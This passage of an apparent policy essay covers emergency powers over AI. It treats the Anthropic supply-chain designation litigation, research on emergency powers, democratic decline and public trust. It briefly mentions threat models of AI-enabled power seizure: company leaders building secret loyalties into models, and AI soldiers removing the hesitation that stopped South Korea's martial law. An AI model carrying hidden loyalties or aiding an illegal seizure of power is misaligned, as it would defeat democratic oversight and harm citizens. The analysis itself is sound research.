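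The D.C. Circuit behaved more as they would expect. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even on an expedited schedule, the court took 200 days to rule, and the department had given itself only 180 days to remove Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 11 September the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, so a victory in the appeals court would have come after most of that work had moved.

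Having two laws to rely on also gave the government two chances to win. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account, points out that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved. As in Michigan's COVID emergency, the government could use the looser law when it could not rely on the stricter one.

The case is weak evidence of how courts would handle a secret abuse of AI. Anthropic knew what the government had done, could afford to sue, and could quote the president's and Hegseth's posts as evidence of their motives. People under secret surveillance might never learn they had grounds to sue. Neither court ruled on whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the case concerned the government's treatment of a supplier. The government did not openly defy Lin's orders,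 so the case also doesn't show what would happen if it did.

The September ruling could also discourage developers from adopting one of the protections against a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, but the majority held that training a model to refuse tasks can make its supplier a security risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Training a model to refuse to help with a coup should be safe for a supplier even under a contract for "all lawful uses", since a coup is unlawful. But a president attempting a coup would claim it was lawful, and a cautious supplier might leave the refusal out.

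### Whether a weak state is any safer

Keeping the state weak would leave much of this power with companies. In April 2026, Anthropic itself decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws, though it briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access. A less careful company could have kept such a model for itself, gaining the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. A company's leaders could also build secret loyalties into a model more easily than a president could, and a government without skilled testers would be unlikely to find them.

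This is a good answer to anyone who wants the state to stay out of AI altogether, but it does not show that the state should hold the same power itself. Officials who check models for secret loyalties make a coup harder for a president as well as for a company's chief executive, provided someone outside the executive branch also sees the results. A national project that gives a few officials exclusive access makes a coup easier. In Mann's terms, the state needs more infrastructural power over AI companies, but that doesn't require more despotic power.

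A legislature could attach a new check to each new ability the state gains. If the police gained AI surveillance, judges could receive records of every search. If the army replaced soldiers with machines, it could buy them from several suppliers so that no single group controlled them all. Checks like these would help society keep pace with the state, as Acemoglu and Robinson recommend.

The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies does not limit how the government uses AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies, including Anthropic, agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These commitments may restrain the companies, although each company hires its own auditor.

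Foreign rivals are a harder problem. If a dictatorship built an army of autonomous weapons, a democracy that refused to build one could lose a war to it, and its safeguards would then protect nobody. This is a real argument against Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, at least once such weapons become reliable, but a weak one against its limit on mass surveillance of Americans, because that surveillance would do little to stop a foreign army.

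## Do emergency powers reduce harm, and do they end?

Supporters of emergency powers expect them to save lives, while critics expect leaders to keep the powers after the emergency ends. Researchers can test both claims because governments have declared hundreds of emergencies since the 1970s. The emergencies they have studied followed floods, epidemics, wars and unrest, not AI disasters.

### Deaths in natural disasters

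In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) asked whether fewer people die in disasters when the constitution gives the executive more emergency power. They chose natural disasters because a government can provoke a riot and then use it to justify an emergency, but it doesn't cause earthquakes. They used up to 1,511 observations, each covering one country in one year, from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They counted only disasters that affected at least one person in every thousand.

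A large earthquake kills more people than a small one under any constitution, so they compared death tolls at a given severity. In simplified form, their equation is

ln K = α + β ln A + γP + controls + ε

where K is the number of people killed, A is the number affected, and P is the power the constitution gives the executive during an emergency, on a scale from 0 to 1. P combines the last three elements of their index: dissolving parliament, suspending rights, and censoring the media or taking property. The controls include income, population, region, type of government and the previous year's deaths.

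γ was positive and statistically significant, whereas it would be negative if emergency powers saved lives. Stronger powers were therefore associated with more deaths. If γ were 1, for example, a constitution scoring 0.3 higher would be associated with 35 percent more deaths in a disaster of the same size, because e^0.3 is 1.35.

The ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference to the overall death toll. When Bjørnskov and Voigt analysed the elements of emergency powers separately, the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the result.

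They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, at the expense of relief. After a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic in the early 1930s, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law, imposed "emergency taxes" and established one of the region's longest dictatorships. In the data, stronger emergency powers were also associated with more government spending and regulation after disasters, and with more repression after the most serious ones.

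The pretext explanation is less convincing because the same study found that the extra deaths didn't depend on whether the government declared an emergency. If leaders were abusing emergency powers, the deaths should be concentrated where leaders had invoked them. The estimates for declarations were imprecise, so the pretext explanation could still be right. But the constitution may instead reflect something else about the country that explains the deaths.

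Weak administration may explain both strong emergency powers and higher death tolls. People writing a constitution for a country with few competent officials might give the president more power to compensate, and more people would die there whatever the constitution said. Bjørnskov and Voigt control for income and use distance from the equator as a proxy for state capacity, but this is a poor substitute for direct measures such as the number of engineers and ambulances. They also suggest that a powerful executive may get in the way of private relief. They found almost no relationship between how many disasters a country has and how strong its emergency provisions are.

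The result applies only partly to AI. None of the powers in P is a power to shut down a company's model, so the study provides little evidence about a kill switch. It does give a reason for an AI emergency law not to allow the suspension of civil rights. The work may also differ. Flood relief needs thousands of people who know where their neighbours live, while stopping a dangerous training run might need only an order to a single data centre. But if an AI-assisted cyberattack disabled hospitals across a country, the response would be much more like flood relief.

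### Deaths from Covid

The Covid-19 pandemic gave nearly every government the same problem at the same time. Researchers at the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish centre that measures democracy, used it to study whether governments that broke democratic standards saved more lives. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020) lists nine kinds of violation, including discriminatory measures, restrictions on the media, abusive enforcement, and new executive powers with no sunset clause and no oversight. In April 2020 the researchers considered 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline, but found that another 47 had responded without endangering democracy.

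The team later followed 144 countries through 2020 and found no relationship between these violations and reported Covid deaths. Governments that censor the press may also hide deaths, but that would make their results look better, so it can't explain why violators did no better than other countries.

This finding concerns governments that broke the nine standards, for example by jailing people for what they wrote about the virus. It doesn't show that restrictions were useless. A government could close schools and ban large gatherings without breaking any of the standards, and about half of all states got through the first half of 2020 without declaring a state of emergency. In the case of AI, a government might shut down a dangerous model and also forbid journalists to report on the shutdown. Nothing in the Covid data suggests that the ban on reporting would make anyone safer, though secrecy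 might be more useful against someone trying to steal a model's weights than against a virus.

### How much more likely democratic decline becomes

Emergency powers might be too dangerous even if they saved lives. In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. In the second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the figure is 75 percent. Both editions cover the same number of countries and the same years, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on the method of analysis.

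Either percentage means little unless we know how often democracies decline anyway. *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), Lührmann and Rooney's summary of the first edition, gives 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. Sixty democracies over 43 years make at most 2,580 country-years, so a decline began in about 2 percent of them. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because some of the sixty were democracies for only part of the period. The table uses 2 percent as the yearly risk without an emergency.

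| | Chance of decline in one year | Chance of decline within five years |
|---|---|---|
| **No emergency** | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| **Emergency, first edition's figure** | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| **Emergency, second edition's figure** | 3.5% | 16.3% |

On the higher estimate, a year under an emergency raises the risk of democratic decline by about 1.5 percentage points, or one extra decline for every 67 such years. Most democracies that declare an emergency get through it without such a decline.

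Whether 1.5 points is acceptable depends on what the emergency prevents and how long a decline would last. A democracy that declines today may recover within a generation. If AI made the decline permanent, an emergency would be worth declaring only if it reduced the chance of some equally bad catastrophe by more than 1.5 points. An emergency declared to shut down an AI system that had a 10 percent chance of killing millions of people could easily meet that standard, but extending it for ten years after the shutdown probably couldn't.

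Good Authority also reports that 86 percent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. Of 96 episodes of decline in democracies between 1900 and 2019, with or without an emergency, 77 (80 percent) ended in breakdown. The two rates are close, so the 86 percent figure is limited evidence that emergencies make collapse more likely.

### Cause or symptom

Countries in trouble are more likely to declare emergencies and to lose their democracy, so the trouble itself could explain much of any link between the two. The first edition's title compares an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

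Suppose states of emergency have no effect on democracy. Out of 1,000 country-years, 800 are calm, each with a 1 percent chance of democratic decline, and 200 are troubled, each with a 4 percent chance. Governments declare an emergency in 10 percent of the calm years and 40 percent of the troubled ones.

| | Calm years | Troubled years | Expected declines | Rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
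| **Emergency** | 80 | 80 | 4 | 2.5% |
| **No emergency** | 720 | 120 | 12 | 1.4% |

In this example, decline is 75 percent more likely under an emergency, even though the emergencies had no effect. That figure happens to match the one in the second edition. Lührmann and Rooney adjusted for differences such as economic development and inequality, which would remove some of the distortion, but a president's existing intention to stay in office for life is much harder to adjust for.

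Comparing different kinds of crisis can also help show whether emergency powers cause democratic decline or are a symptom of it. If the legal powers alone were enough to damage democracy, they should do so after a flood as well as after a riot. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found no decline linked to natural disasters, but a decline after emergencies over domestic, man-made events.

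Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, found a similar pattern in 170 countries between 1960 and 2019. They compared each country with its own record in other years, after accounting for worldwide trends. Emergencies declared over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with declines in democracy, and those over natural disasters with gains. Emergencies over terrorism were not associated with either. They suggest that a disaster can expose incompetence and bring new groups into politics. After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico, for example, public criticism forced the ruling party to recognise opposition groups.

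The size of the gain is hard to believe. Declaring a state of emergency over a natural disaster was associated with a rise of 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale of electoral democracy, about 17 times the rise associated with the disaster itself. Rydén and colleagues also don't publish their results for conflict, protest and terrorism. Their sample includes dictatorships, which have more room to improve than the democracies that Lührmann and Rooney studied. Still, two studies with different samples found that emergencies declared over natural disasters don't usually damage democracy, which suggests that the political conflict behind an emergency matters at least as much as the legal powers.

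If a faulty AI model accidentally shut down the power grid, the emergency would have much in common with a flood, but it would have more in common with a riot if a president blamed the opposition's supporters. The cause of an AI failure may be unclear for weeks, which would give a president more freedom to choose an explanation than after an earthquake. This is a reason for an independent technical body to publish what it knows about the cause early on.

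Peltz also found less abuse in countries with an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate the government, and well-designed emergency provisions. This is encouraging for people who want to limit emergency powers in advance. But countries with independent courts tend to have other advantages too, so the finding doesn't show that adding a clause to a law would be enough.

### How often governments break their own rules

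A limit on emergency powers is useful only if governments obey it. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) compared 853 emergency declarations with the constitutions in force and judged 115 declarations, about 13 percent, unlawful. A government could break the rules by declaring the emergency improperly, ignoring the constitution during the emergency, or continuing it beyond the legal time limit.

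Unlawful emergencies were more common under autocracies, after political turmoil, and where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. At least part of this last pattern is no argument against requiring more approvals, because a leader who needs nobody's approval can't break the law by failing to get it. The figure of 13 percent measures how often governments break the rules they have, so a country with hardly any rules can have a low rate.

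Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies. Governments were also more likely to act unlawfully in countries with better rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. Perhaps law-abiding governments found that rules written for a short war or a flood did not fit an epidemic that lasted two years.

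The same could happen in an AI emergency, which would also be of an unfamiliar kind. A government that wants to obey the law may still break it if the law has no category for what is happening. California's recommendations and the federal kill switch bill would at least create a category. But the finding about permissive provisions is a reason not to make it so broad that it covers everything.

### The ratchet

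The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why emergency powers outlast emergencies in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. He argued that the US government grew during the two world wars and the Great Depression and shrank only part of the way back afterwards. In his account, officials and businesses that benefit from a new programme defend it and the public gets used to it, so the government is already larger when the next crisis begins.

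A simple measure of the ratchet is the share of the increase that remains:

r = (after − before) ÷ (peak − before)

Let r be the share of an emergency change that remains afterward, so r is 0 if everything returns to normal and 1 if nothing does. Its value depends heavily on what one measures. US federal spending rose from about 10 percent of GDP in 1940 to about 43 percent in 1944 and was back to about 11 percent by 1948, which gives an r of only 0.03. But Congress also improved tax collection in 1943 to help pay for the war, by making employers withhold income tax from wages, and they still do.

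The power that lasted was infrastructural, in Mann's terms. Something similar might happen after an AI emergency. An order to shut down a model is conspicuous and expensive, so companies would press for its end. A system that lets officials monitor every large data centre would attract much less opposition once it was running. Some people would want to keep it because it might prevent the next disaster, and keeping an emergency measure isn't always a mistake. The problem is that nobody would have decided in calm conditions whether to build it.

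Higgs's theory is also hard to test because governments in rich countries grew throughout the twentieth century, including those that stayed out of the wars. Some of the growth that looks like a ratchet might have happened later anyway.

### American emergencies that don't end

In 1976 the US Congress tried to stop national emergencies from continuing indefinitely. Four were in force, the oldest since 1933. The National Emergencies Act ended the powers that depended on them and made any new emergency expire after a year unless the president renewed it.

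U.S. presidents routinely renew states of emergency. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors have kept it in force for more than four decades. In *We Are Already in a State of Emergency*, Kleinfeld (2017) cites another that began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama.

Congress originally had the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency in force. Under Ackerman's escalator, by contrast, just over a fifth of the legislature could eventually end one. When President Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, both chambers voted to end it. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency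 continued until his successor ended it in 2021.

Counting emergencies exaggerates the problem in one respect, because most long-running ones exist to freeze the assets of particular foreigners. An American citizen could live under dozens of them for years without noticing. But these emergencies keep broad laws available for new uses. In 2025, President Trump used a 1977 law on emergency economic powers, which earlier presidents had used mainly for sanctions, to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world.

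In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 law doesn't authorise tariffs. The ruling ended the president's use of that law for tariffs but didn't end the emergencies. The president then turned to a different trade law, under which tariffs lapse after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

The ruling is evidence that courts don't always give way to a president who declares an emergency, although it came about a year after the first of the tariffs. An importer can at least seek a refund for a year of unlawful tariffs, but a small AI company probably wouldn't survive a year with its only model offline. If a president used emergency powers to take control of a company's most capable model, a ruling a year later might come too late to matter.

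### Limits on governors after Covid

State legislatures reacted to the pandemic by restricting their governors' emergency powers. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky, Ohio and other states also passed limits. The Cato Institute complains that the reforms were needlessly partisan because they came only after governors had used the powers.

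Pennsylvania's governor declared an emergency over opioid addiction in January 2018 and renewed it every 90 days for more than three years. The amendment then required the legislature's consent for renewals, so the legislature could end the emergency simply by not voting to extend it. The emergency ended soon afterward, in August 2021.

This is close to a natural experiment, because the governor, the legislature and the opioid crisis were much the same before and after the change. It suggests the default matters a great deal. But it is only one case, and different parties controlled the governorship and the legislature. People were also still dying of overdoses when the emergency ended, and a limit that reliably ends emergencies will sometimes end one too early.

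### When emergencies do end

Some governments give up emergency powers roughly on time, but the formal end of an emergency can hide powers that remain in ordinary law.

| Emergency | How it ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| **Finland, 2020** | The government stopped using its emergency law after about three months | Ordinary health law, and a second, shorter emergency in 2021 |
| **New Zealand, 2020** | A national emergency, renewed seven days at a time, lapsed after seven weeks | A new Covid law, which parliament passed as the emergency ended |
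| **France, 2015–2017** | An emergency over terrorism lapsed after parliament had extended it six times | A counterterrorism law that kept several of the police powers |
| **United States, Patriot Act** | Two of 16 temporary surveillance powers lapsed in 2020 | The other 14, which Congress had made permanent in 2006 |
| **Turkey, 2016–2018** | The emergency ended after two years | A new constitution that lets the president govern by decree |

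In New Zealand, each renewal was a new decision, and legislators had to write down which restrictions they wanted to keep. The Patriot Act's sunset clauses worked less well. They forced Congress to debate the powers, but Congress mostly made them permanent.

Turkey is the most serious case in the table. After an attempted coup in 2016, the government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs, according to Good Authority. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how the government changed the constitution while the emergency restricted political activity and public debate. By the time the emergency ended, the president no longer needed it. A time limit is therefore not enough unless the law also forbids constitutional changes during an emergency, and perhaps for some months afterward.

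Hungary's leaders avoided the end of one emergency by starting another. Since 2015, the country has had overlapping emergencies over migration, Covid and the war in Ukraine, often with powers that had little to do with the crisis. A government could do the same with AI, because it could nearly always cite a new model, a new attack or a new foreign rival to justify the next declaration. A legislature could make this harder by limiting the total number of emergency days, whatever their cause, over a fixed period such as two years.

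South Korea's emergency ended fastest. President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but legislators got into the building and voted to end it within hours. The Israel Democracy Institute credits large crowds, the parliament's staff and some hesitation among the security forces for this outcome. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI soldiers would remove this kind of hesitation.

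The institute studied five countries that had already suffered a serious democratic decline, so its cases show how emergencies can speed up a decline but not how often they do. The table above is no more representative, because few historians study quiet emergencies that ended on schedule, and nobody keeps a complete count of them.

### Evidence that would settle the question for AI

Researchers can't wait for enough AI emergencies to compare them the way Bjørnskov and Voigt compared disasters, because that many emergencies would do too much harm. Suppose 13 percent of emergencies are unlawful under existing rules, and a better law would halve that share. Detecting the difference reliably would take more than 300 emergencies under each set of rules, or more than 600 in total.

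Rehearsals could answer some of these questions much sooner. An agency could give teams of officials realistic reports of AI incidents, some of them false alarms, and randomly assign each team one of three sets of rules. Some teams could order a shutdown alone, some would need a technical body to confirm the danger, and some could order only a short pause at first. The agency would then measure how long each team took, how many real threats it missed and how many harmless systems it shut down. The case for letting officials act alone would be much weaker if confirmation added twenty minutes and prevented most mistaken shutdowns, and much stronger if it added three days.

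Smaller, real orders would provide a different kind of evidence. For each, an independent office could record when officials learned of the danger, what evidence they had, what they ordered, and how and when the order ended. The office would also need to record incidents in which officials decided not to act, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the orders had reduced the harm. If some US states adopt shutdown powers and others don't, researchers could compare how similar incidents develop in each. The comparison would be imperfect, because one company's model runs in every state.

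It is harder to learn whether leaders would give the powers back. Suppose officials issued ten AI emergency orders and all ten ended on time. The true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, because at that rate ten orders in a row would end on time about 5 percent of the time. Thirty successes in a row would lower the upper limit to about 10 percent. Even then, most of the orders would concern modest dangers, and a president who returns control of a customer-service model after a week might act very differently with a system that could keep him in office.

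## How emergency rule affects public trust

A leader who wants to keep emergency powers needs the public to tolerate them. At the start of a crisis the public usually does, because of the rally effect, a rise in support for the government. But a rise in support during the first month is weak evidence of whether people will trust their government ten years later.

### What lockdowns did to support for governments

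*The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) used an online survey that happened to be running in 15 Western European countries between 2 March and 3 April 2020. Seven of them began a strict national lockdown during the survey, from Italy on 13 March to the Netherlands on 24 March. The survey company sent invitations in batches, so some people answered just before their country's lockdown and others just after. The two groups were similar in age, education and interest in politics, so comparing them is close to running a randomised experiment.

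In simplified form, the researchers' equation is

S = α + βL + γD + ψT + controls + ε

where S is a person's political support, L is 1 if the person answered after the lockdown began and 0 if before, D is the country's reported Covid deaths at the time, and T is the number of days since the survey started. The effect of the lockdown is β.

Support for the party of the prime minister or president rose by about 4 percentage points. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy each rose by about 3 percent of the full scale. Closing schools or workplaces had no such effect. People's political views didn't shift to the left or right.

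Bol and colleagues think citizens judged the lockdowns necessary and rewarded the governments that imposed them. The researchers argue that if people had simply been rallying out of fear, support should have risen with the death toll or as days passed, but neither pattern was statistically significant.

In *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, Schraff disputes the view that lockdown itself raised political trust. In a Dutch household survey from March 2020, the apparent effect of the lockdown came from a trend that had started before it. Schraff argues that rapidly rising infections made people so anxious that they stopped judging how well institutions were performing and clung to them "as a lifebuoy".

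A trend can look like a lockdown effect. Suppose trust rises by 0.3 points a day for 20 days because people are increasingly afraid, and a lockdown with no effect begins after day 10. On average, people surveyed after the lockdown begins answer ten days later than those surveyed before it, so their trust will be 3 points higher.

Bol and colleagues' equation allows for a steady trend, so a steady rise in fear can't explain their result. But fear probably didn't rise steadily in March 2020. Infections were growing exponentially, each country was at a different stage, and deaths followed infections by weeks. The equation's linear trend and death count may not account well for changes in fear under those conditions.

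Other evidence also suggests that fear mattered more than policy. *Crisis signaling* points out that leaders gained popularity at the start of the outbreak whether they gave early warnings, as Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel did, or played down the danger, as Donald Trump and Boris Johnson did. According to research reviewed in *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity*, trust in Germany rose more where the health threat was worse but didn't depend much on the local response. Hegewald and Schraff, in *Who rallies around the flag?*, followed the same Dutch people before and during the first wave and found that trust rose most among older people, who had most to fear from the virus.

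If fear drives the rally, a government that handles an AI danger well may get no credit for it. In 2020 people could follow the death toll every day. If a government shut down a dangerous AI model before it hurt anyone, there would be no death toll, and the public would mainly notice that a service it used had stopped working. A government that acted too late might get a bigger rally, at least for a while.

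### How long the rally lasts

Most studies of the Covid rally cover only its first few weeks. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* describes research on the first three weeks of Denmark's lockdown and the first 18 days of New Zealand's, and calls the duration of these effects "poorly understood".

*Rally 'round the Flag* (Kritzinger et al., 2021) followed opinion for longer in Austria and France. Austria had a strong rally, closely tied to how much people feared for their health, but trust was nearly back to normal within a few months. The paper found no rally in France, where opinion divided along party lines.

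The timing of the Austrian rally is encouraging for Ackerman's escalator, under which an emergency first needs a 60 percent majority about three months after it begins. By then, a legislator who votes against an extension would probably face a public that admires the government less than it did in the first week. A simple majority vote in the second week would offer much less protection, because the rally would probably be near its peak.

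The French case may be the better guide for the United States. American politicians already disagree about AI regulation, and a president who used emergency powers against an AI company might please his own voters and alarm everyone else. His opponents in Congress would then find it easier to resist him, but citizens might also ignore sound advice because it came from him.

### The political scar of epidemics

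The longest-term evidence comes from people who were young during an epidemic. *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy, 2024) combines a database of 47 epidemics and pandemics since 1970 with surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries between 2006 and 2018. It focuses on people who lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25, when political attitudes tend to form.

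For each person, they calculated the average share of the country's population affected by epidemics over those eight years. They then compared people of different ages within the same country. If an epidemic struck in 1991, for example, someone born in 1970, aged 21 at the time, would count as exposed, but someone born in 1960 would not.

In the preferred model, people with the highest exposure were 5.1 percentage points less likely to have confidence in the national government than people with no exposure. About half of all respondents had such confidence, so the drop is considerable. The effect was up to four times larger among people aged 26 to 35 and took about two decades to fade.

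Eichengreen and colleagues also tested whether weak governments made the loss worse. The table shows the drop in percentage points for the most exposed people, calculated by multiplying the published coefficients by the highest exposure.

| | Preferred model | Strictest model | Strong government at the time | Weak government at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence in the national government** | 5.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 13.7 |
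| **Approval of the leader** | 6.2 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| **Confidence in honest elections** | 7.2 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 15.6 |

The strictest model compares only people interviewed in the same country in the same year. Its estimates are smaller partly because everyone compared may have lived through the same epidemic at different ages, so it measures only the extra effect of having been young during it.

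The last two columns cover a smaller group, because the data on government strength begin in 1984. Averaged across the three questions, the loss was more than twice as large under weak governments as under strong ones. The difference was greatest for confidence in the national government and wasn't statistically significant for approval of the leader.

There are good reasons to think that the epidemics caused the loss of trust. People don't choose their year of birth, which determines their age when an epidemic strikes, and living through one at other ages had no similar effect. Diseases that don't spread from person to person had no such effect either. The epidemics didn't reduce trust in most non-political institutions. The exception was the health system, which people may have blamed for a poor response. Exposed people also voted less and were more likely to demonstrate or sign petitions.

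It is harder to show that a weak response was to blame. Eichengreen and colleagues had no data on how governments reacted to past epidemics, so they showed that stronger governments acted faster against Covid and assumed that the same was true earlier. Their measure of government strength combines a government's unity, its strength in the legislature and its popular support, which is different from state capacity. A popular president with a large majority could score well even if the country had too few nurses. An already unpopular government would score badly, and young people might have lost faith in it for reasons other than its response.

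Research on the West African Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, which Eichengreen and colleagues discuss, found that trust in the government and police rose more in the regions with the most exposure, especially where the authorities responded well. So epidemics don't always reduce trust, and a competent response may prevent the loss.

None of this isolates the effect of emergency powers, because the researchers measured exposure to disease rather than to emergency measures. The result also applies better to a large AI disaster than to a small one. Later in life, the most exposed people had incomes about 5 percent lower and were 3 percentage points less likely to have a job, which may explain part of their distrust. A week without an AI model would hardly cause such lasting losses, but an AI-assisted attack that crippled hospitals and businesses for months might.

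Eichengreen and colleagues worry that distrust helps an epidemic to spread and that the epidemic then deepens the distrust. Something similar could happen if AI emergencies came every few years. An agency that mishandled the first one would have to manage the next with less cooperation, because people would not have had twenty years to forget.

### Whether trust makes a response work better

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) looked for factors that might explain why some countries had so many more infections than others. They used infection estimates for 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, corrected for unreported cases. They adjusted these for conditions such as season, altitude, population density and income, then tested 28 measures that governments might be able to change.

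Countries with more trust had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal and every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, the world would have had 12.9 percent fewer infections (uncertainty range 5.7 to 17.8 percent). If every country instead had at least as much trust between people as Denmark, it would have had 40.3 percent fewer (24.3 to 51.4 percent). There had been an estimated 433 infections per 1,000 people worldwide, so these reductions would be about 56 and 175 infections per 1,000.

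Trust between people may matter more because one person's sacrifice does so little alone. People who expect their neighbours to hold parties may see no point in staying at home. Among the richer countries that could get enough vaccine, more trusting ones also had higher vaccination rates. But trust had no clear relationship with the chance that an infected person would die, which depended far more on age.

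The study can't show that trust reduced infections, and Bollyky and colleagues don't claim that it did. They tested each factor separately, and countries with little trust between people also tend to have more inequality and corruption. Some of the trust surveys date from 2020 and 2021, so governments may have gained trust by controlling the virus.

Trust can also have drawbacks. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review of the research, links trust to better compliance and lower mortality, but reports that people who trusted their government saw the virus as less of a risk. In some US counties, people who trusted one another complied less, because most of their neighbours opposed the rules. Even so, *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* links higher social trust to lower mortality overall.

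The 40 percent figure is almost irrelevant to an order to shut down an AI model, because slowing a virus requires millions of people to change their behaviour, while a shutdown may need only a few companies and their engineers to cooperate. Public trust would matter more if an AI-assisted attack disrupted banks, food deliveries or electricity. People who expected others to stay calm would have less reason to empty their accounts or hoard food, and hospitals would cope better if people with minor complaints stayed away when asked.

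### Why preparedness scores failed to predict infections

A government can buy laboratories more easily than it can make people trust each other, but Bollyky and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a country's pandemic preparedness scores and its infections or fatality rate. They used the two main measures of preparedness, the Global Health Security Index and the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation. Burundi and the Dominican Republic ranked low on preparedness but did well on the adjusted figures. Ratings of government effectiveness and state fragility also had no statistically significant relationship with these outcomes.

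This result weakens the case for building state capacity in advance, but less than it seems to. The researchers adjusted infections for national income before testing the effect of capacity. Because rich countries tend to have more capable states, that adjustment may have removed much of the effect. The researchers also set a strict threshold for statistical significance because they were testing so many measures, and a modest effect could fail to meet it.

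Later work gives a more mixed picture. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared preparedness scores with reported Covid deaths in major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, better-prepared countries had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 better-prepared countries had lower death rates (−0.55). *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that better-prepared countries also had more complete records of infections and deaths. More complete records would make these countries look worse in any comparison of reported figures.

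Counting all deaths above the normal level avoids that problem. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries and found that those with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the relationship weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. Advanced economies averaged 57.9 and emerging ones 47.4. Much of the apparent benefit of preparedness therefore came from the difference between richer and poorer countries. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a forecast of deaths.

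In the analysis of 2021, only two of the index's six parts had a significant relationship with excess deaths. These were early detection and the "risk environment", which covers political and social conditions. With only 59 countries and six related scores, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the argument that an AI agency needs to notice danger early.

The framework that Gandhi and colleagues proposed for AI could have the same problem. A country might score well because it is rich and has many programmers, but still respond badly because its leaders ignore a warning.

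### Trading rights for safety

People can accept restrictions from a government they don't trust, and may do so just because they are frightened. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. Early in the pandemic, 77 percent of respondents on average were willing to give up some civil liberties, ranging from 42 percent in Japan to 83 percent in China. People with less income or education were less willing than better-off people in every country, and Black Americans were less willing than white Americans.

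Alsan and colleagues describe the choice with a simple rule. A person gives up a particular right when

R > c

where R is how serious the person thinks the danger is, and c is the level of danger at which the person would give up that right. People set a higher c for privacy than for a free press, for example. A government that wants consent can wait for the danger to grow, or it can persuade people that the danger is greater than they thought.

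The researchers first used weekly differences in local Covid deaths to test whether worry about health causes people to change their minds. When deaths raised worry by one standard deviation, people's willingness to give up their own rights rose by 10.5 percentage points, and their willingness to give up a free press rose by 17.4 points.

In one experiment, half of the respondents saw photographs of overwhelmed hospitals and an explanation of exponential growth. This made them more worried, and the added worry raised their willingness to give up their own rights by an estimated 16 points and their support for relaxing democratic procedures by 13.8 points. People in the control group would support tracking everyone only if it saved at least 55 lives, and greater worry lowered that number by about 14. Worried people were also 22 points more willing to download a contact-tracing app.

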